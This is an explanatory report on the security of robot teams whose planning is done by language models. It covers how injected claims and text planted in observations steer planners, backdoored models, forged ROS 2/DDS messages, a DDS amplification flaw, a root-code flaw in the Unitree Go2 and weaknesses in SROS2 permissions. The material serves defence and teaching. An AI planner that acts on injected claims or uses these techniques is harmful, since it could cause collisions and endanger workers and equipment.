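# Security of robot teams coordinated by language models: messages, shared state, cloud planning and the supply chain

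## How a robot team run by language models is built

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that share a job, such as carrying goods through a warehouse or patrolling a site. Conventional software has long coordinated such groups, with one algorithm to assign tasks and another to compute routes that do not collide. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind behind chatbots, for part of this work. As the team's planner, the model reads the instruction and the robots' observations and reports as text, then writes what each robot should do next.

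Language models are attractive as planners for robot teams because they are flexible. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* that earlier methods need a good deal of engineering for each scenario, while a language model can take on a new task from a description. This flexibility also creates a security problem, because the planner acts on text that can come from many people and machines. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that an attacker may not need to break into a motor controller, because changing the information the model relies on can be enough.

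### One instruction, three robots

An example warehouse has three wheeled robots, A, B and C. Three crates wait at a shared pickup point, and each robot has its own drop-off bay. The shift supervisor types an instruction to bring the crates to their bays and stay out of aisle 6, which staff are restocking. Only robot A has a microphone, so people on the floor can talk to it. The layout resembles the simulated one in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), where the mission succeeds only if every robot delivers.

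This team is hypothetical and more advanced than those in ordinary use. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the warehouse-automation firm Symbotic, report that operators still run one general multi-robot planner at many sites. They use language models offline, as coding agents that adapt the planner's code to one building. But some robots already ship with language models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* that staff at the robot maker Unitree told them the version of its Go2 robot dog now on sale in China uses the language model Qwen3.

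At each step, software gathers what robot A's planner should know into one block of text, the prompt. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues the prompt holds the task and its constraints, earlier states and actions, the objects in the scene, the actions open to each robot, the comments of other planners, and instructions on how to format the reply. Suppose A's camera shows aisle 4 empty. The model replies with an action, driving into aisle 4, and a message for B: "aisle 4 is clear". Huang and colleagues write the step as

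(uₜ, mₜ) = g(xₜ)

where xₜ is everything in the prompt at step t, g is the model, uₜ is one action from a fixed menu and mₜ is an optional message. Their menu includes moving, switching on a camera, inspecting an object and handling cargo.

The action and the message are now handled separately. A parser turns the action into a structured command. Chen and colleagues add a rule-based check here, which sends the reply back to the model if the format is wrong or the action is not on the robot's list. The check does not test whether the action is sensible, and the list can include moves that end in a collision. The command then travels through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used framework for exchanging messages between robot programs, to control software on the robot, which drives the motors. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot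 Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the conference paper that preceded their longer study, sent every basic action through ROS 2 in simulation and connected to Unitree's own ROS 2 software for the physical robots.

The message "Aisle 4 is clear" goes into robot B's next prompt. It is a claim, a statement about the world or the task that one robot passes to another. The prompt also contains the supervisor's instruction and B's own camera report, and unless it marks where each line came from, B's model can tell them apart only by their wording. B is around the corner and cannot see aisle 4, but it plans a route through the aisle anyway.

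Many such statements accumulate over a shift. Several planners rely on a shared context made up of the dialogue history, the map, the task list, stored memories and status reports. A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from and what evidence supports it.

Conventional software usually still runs beneath the language models. In the fleet described in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, a route planner handles the robots one at a time and enters each route in a shared reservation table, which records which robot occupies each floor cell at each moment. This keeps A and B from colliding in aisle 4. The planner decides only the path and timing of a route, and it reports failure if no route exists. It doesn't protect against bad assignments, so a robot sent to the wrong bay still gets a valid route there.

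### Four ways to divide the planning

So far each robot has had its own planner. Chen and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, and later security work has adopted their labels.

With a central planner alone (CMAS in their paper), one model reads the state of the whole team and writes the next action for every robot. The robots do not talk to each other. Robot A sends its view of aisle 4 to the planner, and the planner sends an order to robot B. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) describes attacks in a simulated kitchen on LLaMAR, a system with a similar design. At every step, one LLaMAR model call splits the instruction into subtasks, another chooses an action for each robot, and a third judges which subtasks are complete.

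In peer dialogue (DMAS), each robot has a planner, and the planners take turns speaking. Each comment is added to the next speaker's prompt, so the prompt grows during the dialogue. The dialogue ends when one planner declares the matter settled and writes an action for each robot. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, each planner that receives a message instead chooses its own robot's action and may send another message. Neither version has a central coordinator, so A's claim reaches B directly.

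Plan-first dialogue (HMAS-1) adds a central planner that proposes a set of actions, and the robots then settle the details as in peer dialogue. Huang and colleagues see the proposal as an extra point of trust, since the robots' planners may treat it as authoritative and interpret later messages based on it.

In a planner with feedback (HMAS-2), the centre stays in charge throughout. It drafts an action for each robot, and the robot's own planner checks only that action and agrees or objects. B might object that its path crosses C's. After an objection the centre plans again, until everyone agrees. The robots send nothing to each other, so A's claim reaches the centre as feedback and reaches B as a revised assignment. The ROS framework in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) is similar, with a task manager that assigns work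 by capability. Its robots also report during the work. When one notices an event relevant to the team's tasks, it notifies the manager, which replans.

Chen and colleagues ran each arrangement 40 times on each of four simulated tasks, using GPT-4 as the model. In the two BoxNet tasks, fixed robot arms pass boxes from cell to cell, and collisions can happen only in the second. In Warehouse, mobile robots fetch boxes along set paths. In BoxLift, robots combine their strength to lift boxes of unknown weight. The table shows the share of successful runs.

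| Arrangement | BoxNet1 | BoxNet2 | Warehouse | BoxLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner alone | 75.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 90.0% |
| Peer dialogue | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% |
| Plan-first dialogue | 52.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Planner with feedback | 82.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 100.0% |

The percentages are out of date because they come from a 2023 model with a small context window. A run also counted as a failure if the dialogue outgrew that window or the planners did not agree in time, which heavily penalized peer dialogue. The ranking may have held up better. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) finds the same pattern across the systems it covers, in which a central planner alone cannot correct itself mid-task and copes badly with more robots, while pure dialogue takes many messages and often performs worse. The survey relies partly on Chen and colleagues'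 numbers, so its support is not fully independent.

In these experiments, Chen and colleagues gave every planner full knowledge of the environment. This assumption matters a great deal for security, because a planner could in principle check "aisle 4 is clear" against its own description of the scene. In a real warehouse, robot B knows only what its own sensors show and has to rely on what others report for everything else.

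A team without robot-to-robot messages can also have this problem. Huang and colleagues left only the central planner out of their study because it has no natural path from one robot to the next. But LLaMAR puts all the robots' observations into a single prompt, and Nagaraja and colleagues found that text planted in one robot's observations could affect what the others did.

### Where the parts run

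A robot's planner does not have to run on the robot itself. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the "local" planners were calls to the same commercial model with different prompts.

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes how a single robot's system is typically split between the robot, an edge server and the cloud. The robot carries its sensors, a small computer that estimates its position and state, and the controller for its motors. The edge server, a nearby computer, takes in the user's instruction, turns camera images into descriptions of the scene, assembles the prompt, and matches the language model's plan to a library of skills that the robot can carry out. It also stores the session's memory, the standing prompts and the safety rules. The language model runs on a provider's machines in the cloud.

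In the warehouse, the edge server receives the supervisor's instruction and sends it over the internet to the cloud model with a description of the scene. The model returns a plan, and the server sends the resulting command to robot A over Wi-Fi. Nagaraja and colleagues draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. A trust boundary is where the assumptions about who controls the data change. They count six places where data crosses a boundary: the user, the cloud model, any external camera, outside services such as web tools, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's physical surroundings. They treat the model's output as untrusted advice that may be wrong or unsafe. Their analysis excludes multi-robot coordination, which adds at least one more crossing, between the robots, and a shared context that every planner reads.

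Other layouts use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It can run on a policy server, a separate computer that returns actions over a network. Liu and colleagues point out that a VLA may produce no readable plan, leaving only the movement to check. Many robots also connect to a fleet cloud, the online service through which their maker or operator registers, monitors and commands them.

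### Authentication, integrity, authorisation and freshness

Before robot B acts on a message, four checks are possible.

Authentication establishes who sent a message. If "Aisle 4 is clear" arrives under robot A's name, authentication checks that it came from A and not from a laptop by the loading dock. Sending a message that appears to come from someone else is called spoofing.

Integrity means that a message arrives as the sender wrote it. If the edge server orders robot C to bay 2 and someone on the network changes the 2 to a 3, integrity protection lets C detect the change and discard the order.

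Authorisation concerns what a sender is allowed to do. Robot C may report obstacles, but only the supervisor may reopen aisle 6. If C announces that aisle 6 is open, the other robots should ignore the message even if it is authentic and intact.

A message is fresh if it was sent recently and is not a replay of an old one. If an attacker records A's message "aisle 4 is clear" at nine o'clock and replays it at noon, when a forklift is blocking the aisle, the signature is still valid because A wrote the message. A counter or time stamp exposes the replay, but it doesn't help if A sends a new message about something it saw ten minutes ago.

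These properties are separate, and designers have to provide for each. Zenoh is a messaging protocol that ROS 2 can use, and the *Threat Model* in its specification lists message integrity, peer identity and correct authorisation decisions as distinct things to protect. Liu and colleagues want similar information to accompany each item into the planner: its source, authority, integrity and freshness, plus the set of actions that the source may influence.

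A false claim can pass all four checks. If robot A's camera is dirty, or an attacker controls A, it may report "aisle 4 is clear" when a forklift is in the aisle. The message may still come from the right robot, be unaltered and only a second old, and be one that A is allowed to send.

### Where an attacker can stand

The most limited attacker can only talk to one robot. In the warehouse this is a visitor who speaks to robot A, which makes A the entry robot. Huang and colleagues assume this attacker can try many wordings, watch what the team does, and work out roughly how the planning is organised. The visitor cannot call an action directly, send B a message, or see the prompts or the robots' coordinates. Anything the visitor wants to reach B must first get past A's planner. A printed notice on a shelf gives an attacker a similar way in if the robots read text in their surroundings. LLaMAR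 does not, so in the kitchen experiments Nagaraja and colleagues typed the words directly into a robot's observations, and they therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound.

An attacker on the local network does not need to talk to the robots. In their threat model for a single robot, Nagaraja and colleagues assume that this attacker can watch, alter and replay traffic and inject new messages. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft from the ROS 2 project, gives altering a message and writing to a channel without permission 15 points each, the maximum on its risk scale. Which of these attacks work depends on the protection the operator has switched on. If traffic is properly authenticated and encrypted, the attacker can still delay or block messages but cannot read them or impersonate a robot. Network access alone also does not give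 the attacker access to the inside of a robot or to the model.

An attacker inside robot C is an insider with valid credentials. The insider knows the message format and C's actions, observations and part of the task, and can send claims that pass every identity check without having to manipulate C's planner. If authentication works, the insider cannot send messages as A or as the supervisor. For their experiment, Huang and colleagues also assume that the insider cannot rewrite the control software, tamper with the messaging layer or take over the central planner. A thief with full administrator access to a real robot might be able to rewrite that robot's control software.

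An attacker at the model's provider could read the prompts, which describe the building and the work in progress, and return altered plans. An attacker in the fleet cloud could use the service's own commands, perhaps on many robots at once. Neither attacker could directly control checks that run on the edge server or the robot, such as a speed limit or a stop on contact, unless those checks take their settings from the cloud. A check like the one Chen and colleagues used would give little protection here, because a harmful plan can consist entirely of permitted actions.

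The last position is upstream, in a model, dataset or software package that the operator installs. The attacker tampers with it before the robots start work. A model can carry a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A package can do more ordinary damage. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a third-party object tracker that reports a false distance, which makes the robot following the object suddenly speed up. Upstream attackers usually cannot see the particular warehouse or adjust to it, so they depend on a trigger turning up or on code that opens a connection back to them.

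Attackers can combine these positions, and a robot's final movement rarely shows which one came first. Liu and colleagues therefore classify an attack by the first boundary it crosses. Of the 58 attack studies they had collected by mid-August 2026, 16 involve models, data and the supply chain, and 15 involve the user's instructions. Only 6 involve messaging software, networks and outside services, and only 4 involve communication between robots. A study can count more than once, and they warn that these counts measure researchers' attention, not the likelihood of an attack.

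## How ROS robots exchange messages and how messages are forged

The robots' software constantly exchanges messages that no language model reads, such as positions, laser scans and wheel commands. An attacker on the warehouse Wi-Fi who can add such messages can mislead the planner or move a robot directly, without having to get a false statement past a language model. Whether an attacker can add them depends largely on how ROS delivers messages.

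A robot that uses ROS runs many programs, called nodes. On robot A, one node reads the camera, another estimates the robot's position, and another turns movement commands into wheel speeds. Nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. A node that sends messages on a topic is a publisher, and a node that receives them is a subscriber. Robot A's position node might publish A's position on a topic ten times a second, and the fleet's route planner, the edge server and the supervisor's display might all subscribe to that topic. Each topic has a message type, which specifies the fields in its messages. A position message might contain two coordinates, a heading and a time stamp.

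A subscriber registers for a topic rather than a particular sender, so engineers can replace a camera or add another robot without rewriting the rest of the software. For the same reason, a subscriber normally accepts any message of the right type on the topic, whoever published it.

### Delivery in ROS 1 and ROS 2

Willow Garage, a robotics company, introduced the first generation of ROS in 2007. It relies on a central program called the master, which keeps a directory of topics. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) describes how messages are delivered. A publisher registers its topic and network address with the master. A subscriber gets the addresses of the topic's publishers from the master and contacts each publisher directly. After the two programs agree on a connection, messages pass between them without going through the master. The master also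 stores shared settings, such as the values that tune the motors of a robot arm.

None of these steps requires a password or a certificate. The master registers any program that can reach it, and a publisher sends its data to any subscriber that requests it. DeMarinis and colleagues call this a conscious decision by the designers, who had no clear threat model and were not security experts. The design suits a laboratory network that only lab members can join.

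ROS 2 has no master. *Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025) counts this as a security gain, because the master was a single point of failure. By default, ROS 2 instead uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a networking standard also found in railways, air traffic control and medical equipment. Several vendors and open-source projects supply DDS libraries.

When a ROS 2 program starts, its DDS library announces it by multicast, which sends one message to every machine on the local network that is listening for it. The announcement includes a locator, which is the address and port where others can reach the program. The libraries on other machines reply with their own details, and the two sides then exchange lists of the topics they publish and subscribe to. The libraries connect a publisher to a subscriber if they have the same topic name, the same message type and compatible delivery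 settings. Messages then travel directly from the publisher to the subscriber.

Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues explain in *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol* that multicast discovery lets a system run without any initial configuration. A technician can switch on robot C and the rest of the team will find it, but a stranger's laptop on the same network can be found the same way. DDS has optional authentication and encryption, which operators enable with a set of ROS 2 tools called SROS2, but they are off by default.

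### What a newcomer can do when security is off

The newcomer learns the names and types of the topics through discovery and can then subscribe to camera images, maps and positions. It can also publish false sensor readings, which change the data the robot's software uses to make decisions, or false commands, which can move the robot at once.

DeMarinis and colleagues tried both over the internet. With the operators' permission, they connected to Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington. They received images from its camera at about 1.5 per second and played sounds through the robot. Moving its neck took more effort because it was controlled by a service, the ROS term for a request that expects a reply. ROS rejects such a request unless both programs have the same definition of the service. The laboratory had not published this definition, so the team had to ask for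 it. This requirement is weak protection, because many ROS definitions are standard or public, and the team thought an attacker might be able to reconstruct a private one. The laboratory told them that some neck positions could have damaged the robot.

The team also tested its own Baxter, a two-armed research robot, behind a router that let outsiders reach the master but blocked other incoming connections. The team could not subscribe to the camera, because a subscriber has to open further connections to the robot. It could still publish, because the robot's own programs open the connection to a publisher. The team changed the picture on Baxter's face and sent angles to move its joints. It could also alter the settings of the arm's controller, which might have made the arm swing unexpectedly.

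A newcomer can also flood a topic by sending messages faster than the subscribers or the network can handle, so genuine messages arrive late or not at all. Detectors recognise floods more easily when they have been trained on labelled examples. Boone and Afghah cite a simulation in which a detector trained this way reached 97% accuracy, while one trained without labels reached 64%. Their own detector, which needs no labelled robot data, reached 87.9% on a dataset of floods, crashes and other attacks on a ROS 2 system. A simpler method in the same comparison reached 94.7%, but its other scores match those of a detector that gives every record the same label. Accuracy on that dataset is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector would protect a fleet.

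Maggi and colleagues found errors in several DDS libraries that let a single malformed packet crash the program that received it, which can be enough to disrupt a robot.

### One forged position report

Suppose robot C has stopped in aisle 4 with a jammed wheel. Its position node still reports its correct location ten times a second. An attacker has joined the warehouse Wi-Fi with a laptop and wants robot B to drive into C.

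The laptop takes part in discovery like any other ROS 2 machine and gets the name and type of the topic that carries C's position. It then publishes its own reports on that topic, placing C at bay 2, its drop-off point. DDS connects the laptop to every subscriber, so each one receives both C's true reports and the laptop's false ones, which have the same fields. DDS gives each publisher an identifier, but ordinary ROS programs do not check it. Checking it would prove little without authentication, since Maggi and colleagues note that any participant can pretend to be another.

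Many subscribers keep only the newest position. If the laptop sends 50 reports a second and C sends ten, the position they hold is false about 90% of the time. Subscribers can't detect the forgery from the time stamps, because the laptop can put the current time in every message.

The edge server copies the newest position into the shared context as "robot C is at bay 2". The planner reads this line, treats aisle 4 as free and sends B through it. The route planner uses the same position, so it reserves floor cells for C at bay 2 and none in aisle 4, then gives B a route that looks free of collisions. The supervisor's screen also shows C at bay 2.

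B may still avoid the crash if it has a bumper or laser scanner wired directly to its motor controller, because it can then stop without using the network. But if the scanner's readings also travel over an unprotected topic, the laptop can publish fake scans that show an empty aisle.

The attacker could more simply have sent wheel commands straight to B, but a forged position is harder to trace. The real planner gave the order to enter aisle 4, and the order was consistent with the information it had, so an investigator might blame the language model. The raw position messages contain evidence of the forgery, because C appears to jump between aisle 4 and bay 2 many times a second. A program that rejects physically impossible jumps would catch this forgery, but it might miss one in which the attacker first silenced C and then shifted its reported position gradually.

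### Robots exposed to the internet

In the attacks described so far, the attacker is on the same network as the robots. ROS masters and DDS programs are meant for private networks, but researchers have found both on the public internet.

DeMarinis and colleagues scanned roughly 3.7 billion public internet addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018. They looked for machines answering on the ROS master's usual port, ruled out those running something else, and then read the names of the topics without subscribing to them. The scans found 144, 122 and 102 ROS masters. The masters were in 28 countries, and more than 70% had addresses in university or research networks.

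Most of these masters did not appear to be connected to a working robot. In the first scan, 19 seemed to belong to physical robots with both sensors and motors. Another 37 ran only simulations, and 37 had no other programs running. These categories are approximate because the team inferred them mainly from topic names. Only 41 machines appeared in all three scans. The team was surprised to find two of its own robots, a Baxter and a drone, which it had not meant to expose.

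In November 2017 the team had also searched for Rosbridge, a gateway that connects web applications to ROS, and found 15 instances. Rosbridge can encrypt connections and restrict topics, but both features were off by default.

Scanning for DDS is harder. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of Maggi's co-authors, gives several reasons. The port a DDS program uses depends on its configuration and on how many other programs are running. DDS usually uses UDP, a transport protocol with no opening handshake to confirm that anyone is listening. A program also sends its reply to the locator in an announcement, so a scanner that fills in this field incorrectly may get no reply.

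The researchers therefore sent announcements containing the address of their own collecting server and counted the machines that replied to it. In one month of scanning, part of work they disclosed in 2021, they received replies from 643 hosts in 34 countries, excluding obvious decoys. The hosts belonged to about 100 organisations, and 333 of the hosts were in China. Replies from 202 addresses also revealed private addresses inside the owners' networks.

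These 643 hosts were not necessarily robots, because telecommunications equipment and cloud systems also use DDS. The researchers avoided deeper probing because it might have disturbed machinery. The count could also be too low, since the scan covered only a few default ports. It cannot be compared with the earlier ROS figures, which came from a different protocol and method. Neither project could count robots hidden from the internet but open to anyone on the local Wi-Fi, as in the warehouse example.

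### The discovery flaw of 2021

The DDS scan used a flaw that the researchers had found almost by accident. Mayoral-Vilches recounts that while building test messages, they filled the locator field with the address of Google's public name server because it was easy to remember. Almost immediately, the DDS program they were testing began sending packets to Google. They had assumed that discovery would accept only addresses on the local network, but when they reread the specification, they found that the program was following it.

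An attacker can use this behaviour for a reflection attack, in which a third party's device sends traffic to the victim. The attacker sends an announcement with the victim's address as the locator, and the DDS device directs its replies there. If the replies contain more data than the announcement, the attack also amplifies the attacker's traffic:

amplification factor = bytes the victim receives ÷ bytes the attacker sends

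Maggi and colleagues measured this factor for four DDS libraries. The affected versions in the table come from *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2021), an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| DDS library | Amplification factor | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Connext DDS Professional and Secure | 2.0 | 4.2x to 6.1.0 |
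| Fast DDS | 9.9 | before 2.4.0 |
| OpenDDS | 18.7 | before 3.18.1 |
| CoreDX DDS | 32.8 | before 5.9.1 |

At the highest factor, an announcement of 288 bytes, the size used in the internet scan, would produce about 9,450 bytes of traffic. Maggi and colleagues cite far higher factors, 10,000 to 51,000, for Memcached, a program that web servers use to store data temporarily and one of the worst known amplifiers. But a robot's network has much less capacity than a web server's, so a smaller flood can overwhelm it. In the same scan, 35 hosts kept replying indefinitely to a single packet. An attacker in the warehouse could direct replies from robots A and B at robot C, or use the fleet to send traffic to someone else's computer.

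Vendors could not simply remove this behaviour, because discovery requires a DDS device to reply to programs it has never encountered so that they can join. Replying only to the address a packet came from would not solve the problem, since a UDP sender can fake that address too. A device could ignore locators outside its own network, but some DDS systems span several networks. The specification also requires a device to keep replying until it receives a valid acknowledgement, which a victim that does not run DDS will never send.

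Vendors can still limit the damage, for example by stopping the replies after a set time. Maggi and colleagues call the updates partial mitigations and say that full mitigation requires changing the specification for RTPS, the protocol that carries DDS messages. They also say that the standard's security features do not protect discovery data. CISA agrees that the flaw comes from the standard, but its advisory says that RTI, the maker of Connext, can show customers how to use the secure edition of Connext against the amplification.

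It isn't clear that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. In 2021, CISA knew of no public exploits aimed at this group of vulnerabilities. The Fast DDS version's record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2022) includes a CISA assessment from April 2025 that still lists exploitation as "none". But Mayoral-Vilches wrote in 2025 that some of the DDS vulnerabilities the team reported could still be abused.

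### A DDS message that ran code on a robot dog

The harm a forged message can do depends on the program that receives it. A false position can mislead a planner, and a false wheel command can move one robot. On some versions of the Unitree Go2 robot dog, a DDS message could give the sender control of the robot's computer.

The Go2 has a feature that lets its owner program sequences of actions. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) explains that the software behind this feature accepted programs over DDS without authenticating the sender, so anyone who could publish to it could run Python code of their choice as root, the account with full control of the system. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, found the vulnerability in October 2025, two days after the Go2 they had bought arrived. They linked their test code to a button combination on the handheld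 controller, which also made their access persistent. An attacker who took over a Go2 this way would become an insider and could use any credentials stored on it. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-27509.

Laflamme confirmed the flaw in firmware versions 1.1.7, 1.1.8 and 1.1.9, and in the EDU edition of 1.1.11. Some versions from 1.0.24 to 1.1.4 may also be affected. The original attack failed on the ordinary edition of 1.1.11, where the necessary DDS topics were no longer available. But the vulnerable software behind the topics remained, and the researchers reached it the same day by altering the database in which the Android app stores the owner's programs. This second flaw, CVE-2026-27510, affects versions 1.1.7, 1.1.8, 1.1.9 and 1.1.11. Hiding a topic is therefore a limited defense, because the same code may be reachable another way.

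Unitree released version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026. According to Laflamme, it addresses the app flaw, and Unitree also introduced stricter checks on programs that users upload to its marketplace. His account relies largely on what Unitree told him, and he did not retest a fix that Unitree had mentioned in December. Unitree will probably leave the DDS flaw in the EDU edition, although Laflamme says this could change. He attributes the decision to that edition's requirements, presumably its buyers' need to program the robot directly.

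A team that uses EDU robots therefore cannot count on a firmware update and has to keep strangers off the network that carries DDS. This would not stop every attack on a Unitree robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) also describes attacks through Bluetooth and the maker's cloud service.

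## Authentication and encryption in ROS 2, and their weak points

An operator who cannot keep every unauthorized device off the network can still configure the robots to reject communication from such devices. ROS 2 supports this through SROS2, a set of tools for enabling the security features of DDS. With SROS2 running, the laptop that placed robot C at bay 2 would not have got past discovery, because it could not authenticate as a member of the team.

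Each vendor's DDS library could in principle protect messages in its own way. ROS 2's design article on DDS security explains that ROS 2 uses the methods the standard describes in detail, because every compliant library must support them. This lets robots with libraries from different vendors exchange messages securely.

### From a certificate to an encrypted message

*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the set-up. The operator first creates two certificate authorities, one to sign identities and the other to sign permissions. Each authority is a pair of keys. The private key signs documents, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Every robot needs the public keys. The private keys should stay on a computer kept away from the warehouse floor, since whoever holds them can admit new members to the team.

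The operator then divides the robots' software into enclaves, which are groups of programs that share one identity and one set of permissions. An enclave can cover a whole fleet, one robot or part of a robot's software, but programs that run in the same process have to share an enclave. For each enclave, SROS2 generates a key pair and a certificate, a signed document that ties the public key to the enclave's name.

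Two more signed files hold the rules. The governance file applies to the whole network. By default, it shuts out any program that cannot authenticate, turns on access control for every topic and sets how much of each message to encrypt. The permissions file lists the topics that one enclave may publish to or read from.

When robot C starts up and finds robot A, their DDS libraries exchange certificates and check the signatures. Each library then challenges the other to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. The standard allows two kinds of certificate key, 2048-bit RSA and 256-bit elliptic-curve (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019, *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*).

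The two libraries also agree on a shared secret. In the elliptic-curve version of this step, both start from the same public point G on a curve. A picks a secret number a and sends aG, while C picks a secret number c and sends cG. Each multiplies what it received by its own number:

a(cG) = c(aG)

Both now have the same point. An eavesdropper sees only aG and cG, and computing the shared point from those is believed to be infeasible for an ordinary computer.

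The libraries use this secret to exchange keys for AES, a fast cipher. In one mode, the sender encrypts the message and adds a tag, a short value computed from the message and the key. If anyone changes the message in transit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the message. Another mode adds the tag but leaves the message readable.

### Permissions for one warehouse robot

Robot C should be able to do only its own job, a rule known as least privilege. The table describes in plain words one way to apply this rule. Each part of C's software has its own enclave, and anything not listed is forbidden.

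| Part of robot C | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting programs | C's position, battery level, faults and obstacle reports | C's assignments and the shared map |
| Driving programs | C's wheel commands | C's route, position and laser scans, and the team's stop signal |
| Laser scanner | C's laser scans | Nothing |
| Motor controller | C's wheel speeds | C's wheel commands and the team's stop signal |

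With these permissions, C cannot assign work, redraw the map, reopen aisle 6 or send wheel commands to A and B. An attacker who takes over only C's reporting programs can lie about obstacles but cannot drive C directly. An attacker with full control of C's computer can use the keys of all four enclaves.

The permissions work only if each robot has its own topics. If all three robots published their positions on one shared topic, with the robot's name inside each message, C would need permission to publish there. It could then send a false position under A's name, because DDS checks the topic but not the name in the message. A wildcard that lets C publish on every robot's position topic has the same effect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept wildcards as a compromise when robots come and go or topic names change, but consider fixed permissions less likely to accidentally introduce flaws.

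Few operators would want to write such rules by hand for hundreds of topics. SROS2 can draft them by recording which topics each running program is using, but the recording covers only one instant, so it easily misses brief events such as a service request. The operator then has to run the robots with access control on, look for refused requests and adjust the rules. This process reveals missing permissions but not unnecessary ones, because nothing fails when a program has too much access.

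Permissions also don't stop a program from passing on data it is allowed to read. If the edge server may read C's camera and publish on another topic, it can send the images to programs that have no access to the camera. *Decentralized Information Flow Control for ROS2*, by Pandya, Kumar and colleagues, describes this as poor control over what downstream programs do with data, and presents Picaros, a system built to track and restrict such flows.

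### Access that outlasts its withdrawal

An operator may need to change a robot's permissions during a shift, for example when the robot moves to a zone with different doors. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied what an insider can do at that moment. They assumed that one robot belonged to the attacker, that the operator had configured SROS2 correctly, and that the attacker could neither forge certificates nor break the encryption.

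ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to analyse exhaustively. The team traced how messages pass through the code, narrowed it down to 23 key functions and wrote a formal model of them. A model checker, a program that searches through the states a system can reach, then looked for violations of six requirements taken largely from the ROS 2 threat model of Moulard and colleagues. Two of these requirements, for publishing and for reading, amount to:

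at every moment, the rights DDS enforces = the rights the owner has set

The team checked a small example with two programs and two topics, and found four flaws in all three ROS 2 releases it examined (Eloquent, Foxy and Galactic). This method can find real flaws but cannot show that there are no others.

Two of the flaws let a robot keep access that its owner has withdrawn. When the owner issues new permissions, SROS2 replaces the old file but does not revoke it. An attacker can save a copy and load it later, and the copy passes inspection because its signature is still valid. An attacker can also avoid restarting a program, which then keeps its old rights because DDS reads permissions only when a program joins the network.

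In a simulated airport terminal, a cleaning robot received permissions for one zone at a time. By keeping each old permissions file, it eventually gained access to every topic the cleaning tasks used, including the controls for automatic doors. It closed doors in front of other robots, so they could not finish their work.

On a simulated campus, a robot that had refused to restart kept its permission to publish on a topic that now carried another robot's GPS position. It sent false positions faster than the other robot could send true ones. The central controller therefore planned a route from the wrong starting point, and the other robot hit obstacles when it followed that route from its real position. This attack is much like the laptop's forged position reports, except that the sender has a valid certificate.

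The attacks also worked on three real TurtleBot3 robots in a copy of an Amazon warehouse scenario, with the central controller in the cloud. The victim ran into walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped because its sensor readings conflicted with its orders, which prevented a collision but still cost the team the use of that robot.

### What an insider can still see

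The other two flaws reveal information. According to DiLuoffo and colleagues, the sender of a secured DDS message can encrypt the content, the details of each part of the message, and the message as a whole. Under SROS2's default governance file, the sender encrypts the content and the details but only adds a tag to the whole message, which leaves the outer header readable.

Deng and colleagues used this in a simulated clinic. Their insider listed the programs and topics on the network with an existing tool for identifying ROS robots. It then checked every minute which map topics each robot was reading to work out where the robots were. It could then tell that one was patrolling between nurses' rooms, another was guiding visitors and another was making deliveries.

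The fourth flaw is that each robot stores its own permissions file unencrypted. This would be harmless if the file covered only that robot, but most of the files in official ROS 2 example projects also contained details of other programs. Operators who copy the examples also copy this flaw, but they can fix it by limiting each file to what its robot needs.

Even if the outer header were encrypted, an observer could use traffic patterns to guess who is subscribed, without decrypting anything. Deng and colleagues noticed that DDS sends each subscriber its own copy of a message, and that the copies leave the same address at almost the same moment and have similar lengths.

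### What has been fixed

Deng and colleagues reported the flaws to Open Robotics, which maintained ROS 2. They describe the suggested mitigation as implemented in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they report only that the development version of ROS 2 had gained instructions for revoking certificates by hand, and that a complete, automatic solution did not exist yet. Developers had also written patches for the readable header, which vulnerability databases have listed since 2019 as CVE-2019-19625 and CVE-2019-19627, but the main version did not include them. The default settings that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published in the same year as Deng and colleagues' paper still left the header unencrypted, though operators can change that setting.

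The two access flaws are harder to remove. An owner could make every robot leave the network and rejoin whenever permissions change, but this would interrupt their work. Deng and colleagues think no patch can fully fix these flaws, because an owner cannot constantly monitor every robot's files and programs over an unreliable network.

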